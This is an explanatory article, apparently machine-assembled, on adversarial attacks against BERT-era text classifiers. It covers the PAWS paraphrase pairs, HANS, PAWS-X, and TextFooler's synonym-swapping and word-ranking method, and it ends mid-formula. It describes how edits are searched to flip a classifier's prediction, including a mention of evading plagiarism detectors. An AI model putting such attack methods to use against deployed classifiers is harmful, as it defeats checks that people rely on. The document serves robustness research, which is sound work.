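# Adversarial examples for language-understanding classifiers: PAWS, synonym substitution and context-based edits

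## Text classifiers and what counts as an adversarial example

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four subjects for a news item. An adversarial example is an input built or altered to make a classifier err where a human reader would not. The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers showed in 2013 that changes too faint for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. In text, the changes are edits to words or letters, and a classifier that scores above 90% on a standard test can fail on most of the same texts after a few such edits to each.

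The best-known demonstrations date from 2019 and 2020. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides a fixed set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. Two programs from 2020, BERT-Attack and CLARE, take their replacement words from a language model. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARE. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model.

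### The tasks, and BERT as a classifier

In sentiment analysis, the classifier decides whether a text is favourable. One reviewer in IMDB, a large collection of film reviews, complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", so the right label is negative. In news topic classification, the classifier sorts texts by subject. AG News, the usual dataset, has four labels: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. An item on the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto belongs under World.

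Other tasks take two sentences as input. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails "A runner wants to head for the finish line". In paraphrase identification, the classifier decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. Word overlap is the extent to which two sentences use the same words, regardless of order. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have complete word overlap but different meanings.

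Most of the work from 2019 and 2020 attacks BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). They trained it in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no labels. The training text is 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and replaces most of them with a blank, and the network learns to predict the missing tokens from the text on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. A model trained to fill in blanks this way is called a masked language model. RoBERTa, which CLARE uses, is another.

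The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the network into a classifier. BERT converts each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version. Every input begins with a special marker, and the marker's vector, C, serves as a summary of the whole text. For a task with K labels, Devlin and colleagues add a single layer, a matrix W with K rows, and compute softmax(CWᵀ), which yields K positive numbers that sum to one. The label with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the model's confidence. Training on labelled examples adjusts W and all 110 million parameters of the pre-trained network. For a two-label task, W contains only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, so almost the entire network comes from pre-training. A sentence pair enters as one sequence with a separator in the middle, so the same design works for all four tasks. Fine-tuned BERT does well by the usual measure,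 accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured 96.1% on Yelp reviews, 94.6% on AG News and 90.7% on SNLI, a collection of NLI pairs derived from image captions.

### The formal definition and the trouble with small changes

Let f be the victim model, x the original text and x′ the edited one. For Jin and colleagues x′ is adversarial if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and sim(x′, x) ≥ ε,

where sim measures how alike the two texts are and ε is a threshold that the attacker sets. Li and colleagues use nearly the same formula. They also assume that f(x) was the correct label to begin with, and they expect human readers to give x′ the same label as x. The assumption about f(x) matters, because without it an edit that happened to repair a wrong prediction would count as a successful attack.

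The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, maps x to u and x′ to v, and the score is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which reaches 1 when the vectors point the same way. TextFooler and CLARE both use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. The score only approximates sameness of meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) cites a correlation of 0.782 between this encoder's scores and human ratings on a standard sentence-similarity benchmark.

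Image attacks need no separate check that the correct label still applies, because people can't see a small enough change to the pixels and so wouldn't relabel the picture. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker as looking for an image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε limits how far the pixel values may move from the original image x. One early method computes the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction to shift each pixel to increase the error, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. In one example, the model labels the altered picture of a panda "gibbon", though a person sees no difference from the original.

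Text has no equivalent of ε, because words are separate items and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". Every edit swaps, adds or removes a whole token, which a reader can see, and one token may be enough to reverse the meaning. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) rejected the idea of representing words as points in a space and moving each one to a near neighbour, since a sentence in which every word has moved slightly reads oddly. An attacker therefore has to search among whole-word edits and check separately that the label still holds.

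Morris and colleagues sort the possible checks into four kinds: whether the edit preserves meaning, avoids new grammatical errors, changes few characters, and avoids arousing suspicion. Changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" alters the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but looks tampered with. The checks that matter depend on the attacker's purpose. For example, someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism detector needs good grammar. An edit can also preserve meaning but change the correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" does when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

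### Oversensitivity and overstability

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) distinguishes two opposite ways a model can go wrong after an edit. An oversensitive model changes its prediction when the meaning relevant to the task has not changed, as with the panda. An overstable model keeps its prediction when that meaning has changed. Jia and Liang illustrate overstability with a pair of sentences, one in which Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and one in which Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. A model that works by matching words treats them as interchangeable.

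Synonym attacks such as TextFooler test for oversensitivity, while the non-paraphrase pairs in PAWS test for overstability. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases. Replacing the second phrase with "flights from Florida to New York" changes the correct label to "not a paraphrase", but a model that relies on word overlap still predicts "paraphrase".

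The formal definition misses this error because the model's answer stays the same, so f(x′) = f(x) and the first condition fails regardless of the similarity score. Worse, if the model correctly changes its answer when the cities are swapped, then f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the definition counts this correct answer as a successful attack whenever the encoder rates the two versions as close enough. The definition works only for edits that preserve the correct label, which the threshold on sim is supposed to ensure but cannot guarantee.

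Under a wider definition, an edited text x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y′, where y′ is the label that human readers would give x′. This definition covers both failures, and Jia and Liang used a version of it. Their attack returns a new answer along with the new text, and they score the model against that answer. They also require that a human would judge the new answer correct. An adversarial example is valid if human readers confirm the label the attack assumes. The drawback is that people have to supply y′. Zhang and colleagues had five people judge each pair they generated, whereas an encoder can score thousands of candidate edits without human help. This is presumably why the automated attacks kept the narrower definition.

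Oversensitivity and overstability need separate tests, which Niu and Bansal (2018) ran in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. A dialogue system's reply should stay the same when "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", but it should change when "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee". A classifier that gave every input the same label would never be oversensitive but would always be overstable. Good results against a synonym attack are therefore not evidence that a model is sensitive to word order.

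### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the label and confidence that the model returns. Each input the attacker submits to the model is called a query. Xu and colleagues regard the black-box setting as more practical because companies seldom publish their models' parameters.

Confidence scores are useful to an attacker because they can change even when the label doesn't. If deleting a word lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, the attacker has learned something about that word. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) assumes the attacker sees only the label, so its attack has to change the label first and then work back toward the original text. It replaces words at up to 30% of the positions, chosen at random, with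 random synonyms until the label changes. Then it restores the original words one at a time, in an order based on a similarity score, for as long as the prediction stays wrong. A genetic search refines the remaining substitutions.

Building some test sets requires no access to the model. Zhang and colleagues built the PAWS pairs without querying the classifiers they later tested, so anyone can run the same pairs on any model.

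### The measures

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has run on them. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a wrong prediction. Some papers give the first and some the second, and converting between them takes some care with the denominator. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues brought BERT's accuracy down from 86.0% to 11.5%. If the attack skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, then out of every 1,000 reviews it attacks 860, of which 115 survive and 745 fall:

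(86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%.

The error rate after the attack is higher, at 88.5%, because it includes the 140 reviews that the model misclassified before the attack. The same formula reproduces success rates that Jin and colleagues report for older victim models. A fall in accuracy from 96.0% to 2.1% on Yelp gives a success rate of 97.8%, and a fall from 84.3% to 3.5% on SNLI gives 95.8%.

The modification rate is the share of an input's words that the attack changes. A rate of 10% means two words in a 20-word review and more than twenty in a 215-word one. Li and colleagues, whose attack can also insert and merge words, count an insertion as one change and merging two words into one that differs from both as two. They average the modification rate and the similarity score over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult inputs can have better averages than one that succeeds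 on them by making more changes. The number of queries measures the attack's efficiency.

All these figures come from particular attacks. When an attack fails, a different search might still find an edit that changes the prediction. Certified robustness is a stronger claim because it requires a proof that no edit in a stated set can change the prediction on a given input.

### From distracting sentences to synonym search

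The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first adversarial examples for text, in 2016. They adapted the gradient method used on images, but Alzantot and colleagues describe the resulting sentences as incoherent. In 2017, Jia and Liang avoided this problem by leaving the original text intact and adding a sentence to it. They attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" their program changed the key words, generated a fake answer of the same type and combined them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.4%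 to 36.4%.

That experiment is hard to classify under the two labels. The prediction changes while the right answer stays the same, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang call it overstability because of its cause, which is that the system cannot tell a sentence that answers the question from one that shares words with it.

Attacks on classifiers followed within a year. HotFlip (2017), a white-box method, uses gradients to choose the single most damaging letter to change. In the item about Soweto, it changed "mood" to "mooP", and the model's prediction changed from World with 57% confidence to Science/Technology with 95%. DeepWordBug and TextBugger (2018) extended misspelling attacks to the black-box setting. Other groups generated whole paraphrases.

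Alzantot and colleagues returned to whole words in 2018 with a genetic algorithm, a search that develops better candidates from earlier ones. Each mutation picks a word at random and finds its eight nearest neighbours in a word space adjusted to bring synonyms together. It keeps the four that a language model rates as fitting best in context, then inserts the one that most raises the wrong label's score. The program keeps sixty edited versions of the text, combines the more promising ones and repeats this for up to twenty rounds. In the IMDB review, "terrible" became "horrific" or "horrifying", two other words were also replaced, and the classifier's prediction changed from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Its success rate on NLI pairs was only 70%, because the sentences averaged nine words and a 25% cap on changes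 allowed just two substitutions in a sentence of that length.

The models attacked in 2017 and 2018 were small networks without BERT's pre-training, so their scores are no guide to later models. Later work kept the experimental design but changed the attacks. TextFooler replaced the genetic search with a faster ranking of words in 2019, and BERT-Attack and CLARE changed the source of the replacements in 2020. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, still report after-attack accuracy, modification rate, similarity and number of queries. In their best case, a new genetic attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a success rate of 92.4% by the conversion above. BAE, a BERT-based attack from 2020, cut it to 27.6%, a success rate of 64.1%. Across their experiments, the new attack also changed nearly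 twice as many words.

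## Human-labelled test pairs: PAWS and word order

A test for overstability needs human-labelled sentence pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Ordinary collections contain few such pairs. Quora Question Pairs, a standard training set for paraphrase identification, has about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Most of its non-paraphrases are questions on related subjects in different words. Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found 247 non-paraphrases with identical words among the 364,000 training pairs, about one pair in 1,500.

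A classifier trained on this data can therefore do almost as well by assuming that sentences with mostly the same words mean the same thing. It correctly labels "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" as paraphrases, but the training does little to teach it when word order matters. The usual test set comes from the same collection, so it cannot reveal that the classifier relies on word overlap.

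### Building the pairs

Zhang and colleagues produced the missing pairs in two ways. The first swaps words within a sentence:

1. A tagger marks the part of speech of each word and picks out the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template. For "flights from New York to Florida" it is noun, preposition, location, preposition, location.
2. A program refills the template from left to right, using each word of the original once and only in a slot with its own tag. Either place name can go into the first location slot.
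3. A language model trained on a billion words scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the best 100 at every step, a method called beam search.
4. The program takes the best complete sentence s′ that differs from the original s, and accepts it if LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0, where LM is the logarithm of the probability under the language model.

If the logarithms are natural, the last rule allows the new sentence to be at most about twenty times less probable than the original. Hand-written rules also removed nearly all swaps that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" to "B and A". About 3% of the source sentences yielded a usable swap.

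Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning. People judged 67% of the Quora swaps and 88% of the Wikipedia swaps to be non-paraphrases. To get paraphrases that also share most of their words, Zhang and colleagues translated each Wikipedia sentence into five German versions, then translated each of those into five English versions, which gave up to 25 candidates per sentence. They kept the candidates whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. The Quora set has no back translations because the translation systems handled the questions badly.

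Many back translations keep the original word order, so the selection also used an inversion rate. The program links each word to the same word in the other sentence, then divides the number of pairs of links that cross by the total number of pairs. With "New York" as one unit, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have five links, which form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The links for "New York", "to" and "Florida" all cross one another, so three pairs cross and the rate is 3/10 = 0.3. The rate measures only reordering, so it can be high even when two sentences mean the same. "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia" have 11 crossed pairs out of 28, a rate of 0.39. At least half of the selected back translations had a rate above 0.02, which is a low threshold.

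Human reviewers then read each swapped sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Of 16,280 Quora sentences, they accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected 1,955. The five annotators then judged the pairs, and Zhang and colleagues dropped those with a three-to-two split. One dropped pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Individual judgements on the remaining Quora pairs matched the majority 95.8% of the time. Each of these pairs had at most one dissenter, so about a fifth of them must have had one.

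Finally, Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels in the Wikipedia set by combining pairs. Suppose s₂ is a swapped version of s₁, and s₁′ is a back translation of s₁. If both are paraphrases of s₁, then s₂ and s₁′ are paraphrases of each other. If only one is, s₂ and s₁′ are not paraphrases. If neither is, the labels don't determine whether s₂ and s₁′ are paraphrases, so the pair was left out. The Wikipedia set has 65,401 pairs (44.2% paraphrases), and the Quora set has 12,665 (31.3% paraphrases). Another 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs without a matching back translation serve as extra training data.

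### Six classifiers trained on Quora

Zhang and colleagues tested six models of increasing complexity. The bag-of-words model encodes each sentence from its single words and adjacent word pairs, and labels the pair of sentences a paraphrase if the cosine between their encodings exceeds 0.5. BiLSTM applies the same cosine rule but encodes each sentence with a recurrent network that processes the words in order, forwards and backwards. ESIM adds layers that compare the two encodings. DecAtt matches words across the two sentences but ignores word order. DIIN and BERT compare words across the sentences and represent each word in its wider context.

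The table gives accuracy in percent. The two middle columns show results on the same 677 Quora-based PAWS pairs, which Zhang and colleagues held out from training.

| Model | Quora test set, trained on Quora | PAWS Quora pairs, trained on Quora | PAWS Quora pairs, trained on Quora and PAWS | PAWS Wikipedia pairs, trained on Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
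| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

After training on Quora alone, all six models scored below 40% on PAWS. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models were making a consistent error. A better comparison is a program that always answers "paraphrase", whose score equals the share of paraphrases in the test. That share is 31.3% in the whole Quora-based set. Zhang and colleagues give no separate figure for the 677 held-out pairs, but it is probably similar, since the bag-of-words model, which has little basis for any other answer when the words match, scored 29.0% on them. BERT scored 33.5%, roughly the same as that program, since the gap between 33.5% and 31.3% is about fifteen of the 677 pairs.

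BERT's confidence was almost as uninformative as its answers. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the pairs by confidence, the area under the precision-recall curve was 35.1%. For a random ranking, this area is about equal to the share of pairs that are paraphrases.

Other studies have reproduced the result. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 91.3% on Quora and 32.2% on PAWS for BERT. Tu and colleagues averaged five training runs per model and fine-tuned for twenty passes through the data, when three or four are usually enough. On PAWS, BERT scored 36.1%, its larger version 40.1% and RoBERTa 42.6%, while a BERT network that started from random weights scored 40.6%. Pre-training added nearly eight points on Quora but did not improve BERT's score on PAWS.

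### Retraining on PAWS pairs

Adding the 11,988 PAWS training pairs to the Quora data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on Quora stayed at 90.5%. The bag-of-words model gained only one point, because it cannot represent the difference between the sentences in most of these pairs.

The models in between, BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt, improved less than their gains suggest. Most Quora-based PAWS pairs are non-paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, and all three models finished below that. Their areas under the precision-recall curve rose to around 50%, so they learned something about which pairs are more likely to be paraphrases, but only DIIN and BERT clearly beat a fixed answer.

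The models differ in the same way on the Wikipedia pairs. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 55.8% if the test pairs have the same balance as the whole set, and the bag-of-words model scored exactly that. DecAtt scored 57.1%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, which carries information about neighbouring words, accuracy rose to 68.6%. They then added an earlier round of training on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs, counting every swap as a non-paraphrase and every back translation as a paraphrase. With this extra training, the modified DecAtt reached 88.8%, while the original version scored 55.8%. Context mattered much more than model size. DIIN has 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million, but with the extra pairs they scored 91.8% and 91.9%.

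Models need several thousand PAWS training pairs to unlearn the shortcut. For both DIIN and BERT, the area under the precision-recall curve on the Quora pairs rose from about 30% with no PAWS examples to 74% with 6,000, and it was still rising at 12,000.

Training on PAWS pairs from one source improves results on pairs from the other, but less than training on pairs from the same source. DIIN trained on Quora alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 46.0% on the Wikipedia pairs, barely above the 44.2% expected from a random ranking. Adding the Quora-based PAWS pairs raised it to 70.5%, and adding the Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9%. On the Quora-based pairs, adding the Wikipedia pairs raised the area from 32.4% to 58.5%, and the 30,397 extra Wikipedia swaps raised it to 70.6%, compared with 77.8% for training on Quora-based pairs. A model that had learned how word order affects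 meaning should depend less on the source of its examples.

Classifiers could also score highly after retraining by recognising the wording of a translation system. In the Wikipedia set, 88% of the swaps are non-paraphrases and 94.9% of the back translations are paraphrases, so the way a pair was made often predicts its label. The balancing step makes this shortcut harder to use by pairing swapped sentences with back translations, and DecAtt's score of 57.1% suggests that word choice reveals little about the label. BERT can pick up subtler cues, however, so it could still be using the shortcut.

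*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on text in scrambled order with one pre-trained normally. Even the model pre-trained on completely shuffled sentences scored within 5 points of the normal model on PAWS. When the shuffling kept blocks of four words intact, the gap was 0.2 points. Much of the sensitivity to word order that a retrained model shows on PAWS therefore probably comes from the PAWS training pairs, and a high score is weak evidence that the model learned this sensitivity in pre-training.

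### What a fixed set of pairs can measure

PAWS can identify a particular cause of error. Its sentence pairs all have high word overlap but differ in whether the two sentences mean the same thing, and people label them. A fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 33.5% therefore points to the word-overlap shortcut rather than unfamiliar vocabulary or doubtful labels. Because every model is tested on the same pairs, the retraining results also show which architectures can stop relying on the shortcut when they are trained on examples where it fails.

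A fixed test set cannot show how badly a given model can fail. Nobody chose the PAWS pairs to target BERT's mistakes, so BERT's 85.0% is only an average, and a search aimed at BERT could find sentences on which it does much worse. Models also make different errors. DIIN correctly classified 280 of 687 Wikipedia test pairs that BERT got wrong, so the pairs hardest for one model would not be the hardest for the other.

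### The same shortcut in natural language inference

In NLI, word overlap can pass for entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that they generated from templates. All the words of the second sentence occur in the first, but only half of the pairs are entailments. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut:

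- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence entails anything made from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of itself, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

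The training data again favours the shortcut. In MNLI, an NLI collection of about 393,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only. A model can classify these correctly by learning that such a negation means contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

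BERT scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set. On HANS it nearly always answered "entailment", and it got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The difficulty of the sentences therefore does not explain BERT's one-sided errors.

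McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the network. In earlier tests, the same pre-trained BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Tu and colleagues later tested the role of the data directly by removing non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest word overlap, and retraining the models. Accuracy on HANS fell until most of the pre-trained models were near chance, while removing the same number of random examples did not cause a comparable drop. The robustness that pre-trained models have on HANS thus depends on a small number of counterexamples in the training set.

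The 247 counterexamples in Quora may do so little for PAWS because PAWS is harder to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each test family. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS they improved slowly and struggled to reach about 90%. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have deeper grammatical structure, and accuracy on them falls as length and depth increase. A perfect score on template-made pairs is therefore easier to get, and is weaker evidence of how well a model handles ordinary sentences.

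Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, and most models then did very well on HANS. In a further experiment, they withheld some sentence types from the added examples, and BERT scored 0% on pairs where a passive sentence entails its active form, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still contained passives that did not entail the second sentence, and BERT had apparently learned to treat passives in general as non-entailing.

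Something similar seems to happen with PAWS. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the Wikipedia training pairs alone. Its error rate on a multilingual version of PAWS was only 15.2%. But it classified as paraphrases 46.6% of sentence pairs that people had rated no higher than 3 out of 5 for similarity, and 32.4% of SNLI pairs labelled neutral or contradiction.

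The training pairs all have high overlap, so none contains two plainly different sentences. To add some, Michail and colleagues replaced the second sentence in a quarter of the non-paraphrase pairs with a random one, which lowered the average error across their ten datasets from 27.5% to 26.3%. Replacing it in three quarters of them made the results much worse, and the model classified 85.3% of the low-similarity pairs as paraphrases. Michail and colleagues offer no definite explanation, but the model may have had too few difficult non-paraphrases left to learn from. Zhang and colleagues mixed PAWS with the full Quora set and saw no loss on Quora, so the mixture may matter as much as the PAWS pairs. Tests on a wider range of sentences would be needed to show whether BERT's 85.0% came with similar errors.

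### PAWS in other languages, and errors in the labels

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the Wikipedia set to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators translated 4,000 of the original evaluation pairs one sentence at a time, without seeing the other sentence in the pair. They could not translate a few, which left 23,659 pairs across the six languages. A machine translation system produced the training data, and every translated pair kept the label of its English original.

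The best method fine-tuned a single multilingual BERT on all seven languages at once. Its accuracy was 93.8% in English, 90.8% in French, 90.7% in Spanish, 89.2% in German, 85.4% in Chinese, 83.9% in Korean and 83.1% in Japanese. When trained only on English pairs, the same network's accuracy ranged from 86.0% in Spanish to 70.5% in Japanese. The bag-of-words model averaged 52.7% after training on the translated data, so word overlap predicts paraphrase as poorly in these languages as in English.

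The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues point out that their translation system worked better for the European languages, and that Chinese, Japanese and Korean differ more from English in structure. Two translators could also render the same name differently, so an error on such a pair may have nothing to do with word order. In one German pair, "Slovak" stays in English in one sentence and becomes "Slowake" in the other.

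The translations also exposed flaws in the English data. Some sentences were untranslatable fragments, such as "It said that Easipower was". Yang and colleagues attribute these to how the original pairs were generated. The best model got 32 of the 2,000 test pairs wrong in all seven languages. Most of these are hard or highly ambiguous, and some have incorrect labels. One pair is labelled "paraphrase" even though "Sarah" marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the first sentence and "Thomas Wright Hill" marries "Sarah Lea" in the second.

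Other researchers have found single errors of the same sort. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to flag suspicious labels in several datasets and asked experts to judge them. In one example, the experts changed a PAWS pair's label from paraphrase to non-paraphrase. Michail and colleagues question the non-paraphrase label of another pair. One sentence has 568 "wz.1902 guns" in the Polish inventory in 1923, and the other has 568 Polish guns "in the inventory of wz. 1902". Llama 3, a language model from Meta, called them paraphrases under three prompts, apparently because it treated wz.1902 as a type of gun. But the annotators' label is defensible, because the second sentence, read literally, makes wz. 1902 the owner of an inventory.

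Michail and colleagues then relabelled the whole Wikipedia training set with Llama 3 and retrained their classifier. The average error rose from 27.5% to between 36.6% and 46.4%, depending on the prompt, and to 34.3% when they accepted "paraphrase" only if all three prompts agreed. They conclude that most of the original labels are good. However, the small Llama 3 model they used had mislabelled 38% to 45% of the multilingual test pairs with the same prompts, so the experiment shows only that the human labels are better than Llama 3's. A fair number of the human labels could still be wrong.

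In *ParaFusion*, Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) call a considerable portion of PAWS noisy but the labelled portion high quality. The noisy part is presumably the 656,000 pairs with automatic labels. None of these studies gives an error rate for the human-labelled pairs. A few percent of wrong labels could not explain BERT's fall to 33.5%, but they would matter when comparing two models that both score above 90%.

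### Paraphrases with few words in common

Paraphrases in PAWS are similar in form as well as in meaning. Jayawardena and Yapa scored six paraphrase datasets for how much the grammatical structure differs within a pair, and on one of their measures PAWS scored lowest, at 37.7%, compared with 57.6% for Quora. A model could do well on such pairs and still fail to recognize that two very different sentences mean the same thing.

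Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, went looking for exactly those pairs. They define two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other, and they use a RoBERTa model trained for NLI to check both directions. A second model, BLEURT, scores how similar the sentences are, usually between −2.2 and 1.1. Crowdworkers received a sentence and had to rewrite it so that the meaning stayed the same and the form changed as much as possible. The payment in dollars was

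reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²,

where m is 1 if the NLI model finds entailment in both directions and 0 otherwise, and b is the BLEURT score. At b = 0 a successful rewrite earns 25 cents. At b = −1 it earns almost the full dollar, and at b = 0.5, the cut-off for passing the task, less than a cent.

The workers made 5,007 attempts, of which 53.1% passed. They found at least one passing rewrite for 75.5% of the 1,631 source sentences. Nighojkar and Licato also trained T5, a text-generating model, with a loss that shrank as its rewrites earned more. Only 6.1% of its attempts on news sentences and 8.6% on Twitter sentences passed, but it could try up to fifty times per sentence.

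A RoBERTa classifier trained on paraphrases from Twitter did poorly on the workers' pairs. Nighojkar and Licato measured its performance by the Matthews correlation between predictions and labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier scored 0.222 on the workers' pairs, compared with about 0.35 on an older collection of news paraphrases. Adding 3,746 of the workers' pairs to the training data raised the correlation on a held-out set of them from 0.218 to 0.440. Adding T5's pairs as well raised it to 0.525. The workers' pairs were far fewer than T5's but raised the correlation more per example.

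A classifier that misses these paraphrases is oversensitive to wording, but the labels are less reliable than those in PAWS because they come from the NLI model rather than human judges. That model classified "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, but not a sentence about a magistrate "in Fort Lauderdale, Florida" and one about a magistrate in Fort Lauderdale. BLEURT, the measure of form, also makes errors. It gave "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." a score of −0.871, which makes the rewrite worth about 97 cents although it adds only two short words and a spelling mistake. Workers could check the payment for a draft before submitting it, so they had a direct incentive to find such errors in both models.

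## Automated attacks that swap in synonyms: TextFooler

Unlike PAWS, TextFooler targets one particular model by replacing words in each test input until that model misclassifies it. In an example from *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library of such attacks, TextFooler reverses a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction by replacing "perfect" with "spotless".

### Word vectors that separate synonyms from antonyms

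The attack needs synonyms for any word it might replace. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and antonyms often occur in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "east" include "west", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this by moving the vectors after training. They define the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of their vectors, and minimise the sum of three penalties:

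- Each pair of antonyms costs max(0, 1 − d), which falls to zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
- Each pair of synonyms costs d, which pulls the two words together.
- Each pair of words that were neighbours in the original space costs max(0, d′ − d), where d′ is their new distance. This keeps the rest of the space roughly in place.

Existing dictionaries and paraphrase lists supplied 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "east" in GloVe are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The best adjusted vectors correlated at 0.74 with human rankings of word similarity, up from 0.69, while the average human annotator reached 0.78. Many neighbours are still not synonyms. For example, "London" and "BBC" are near "British", and "afford" is near "expensive".

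### Ranking words by deletion

TextFooler begins by deleting each word of the input in turn and querying the victim model with the rest. Let F_Y(X) be the model's confidence in the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the confidence lost:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, Jin and colleagues add the confidence that Z gains:

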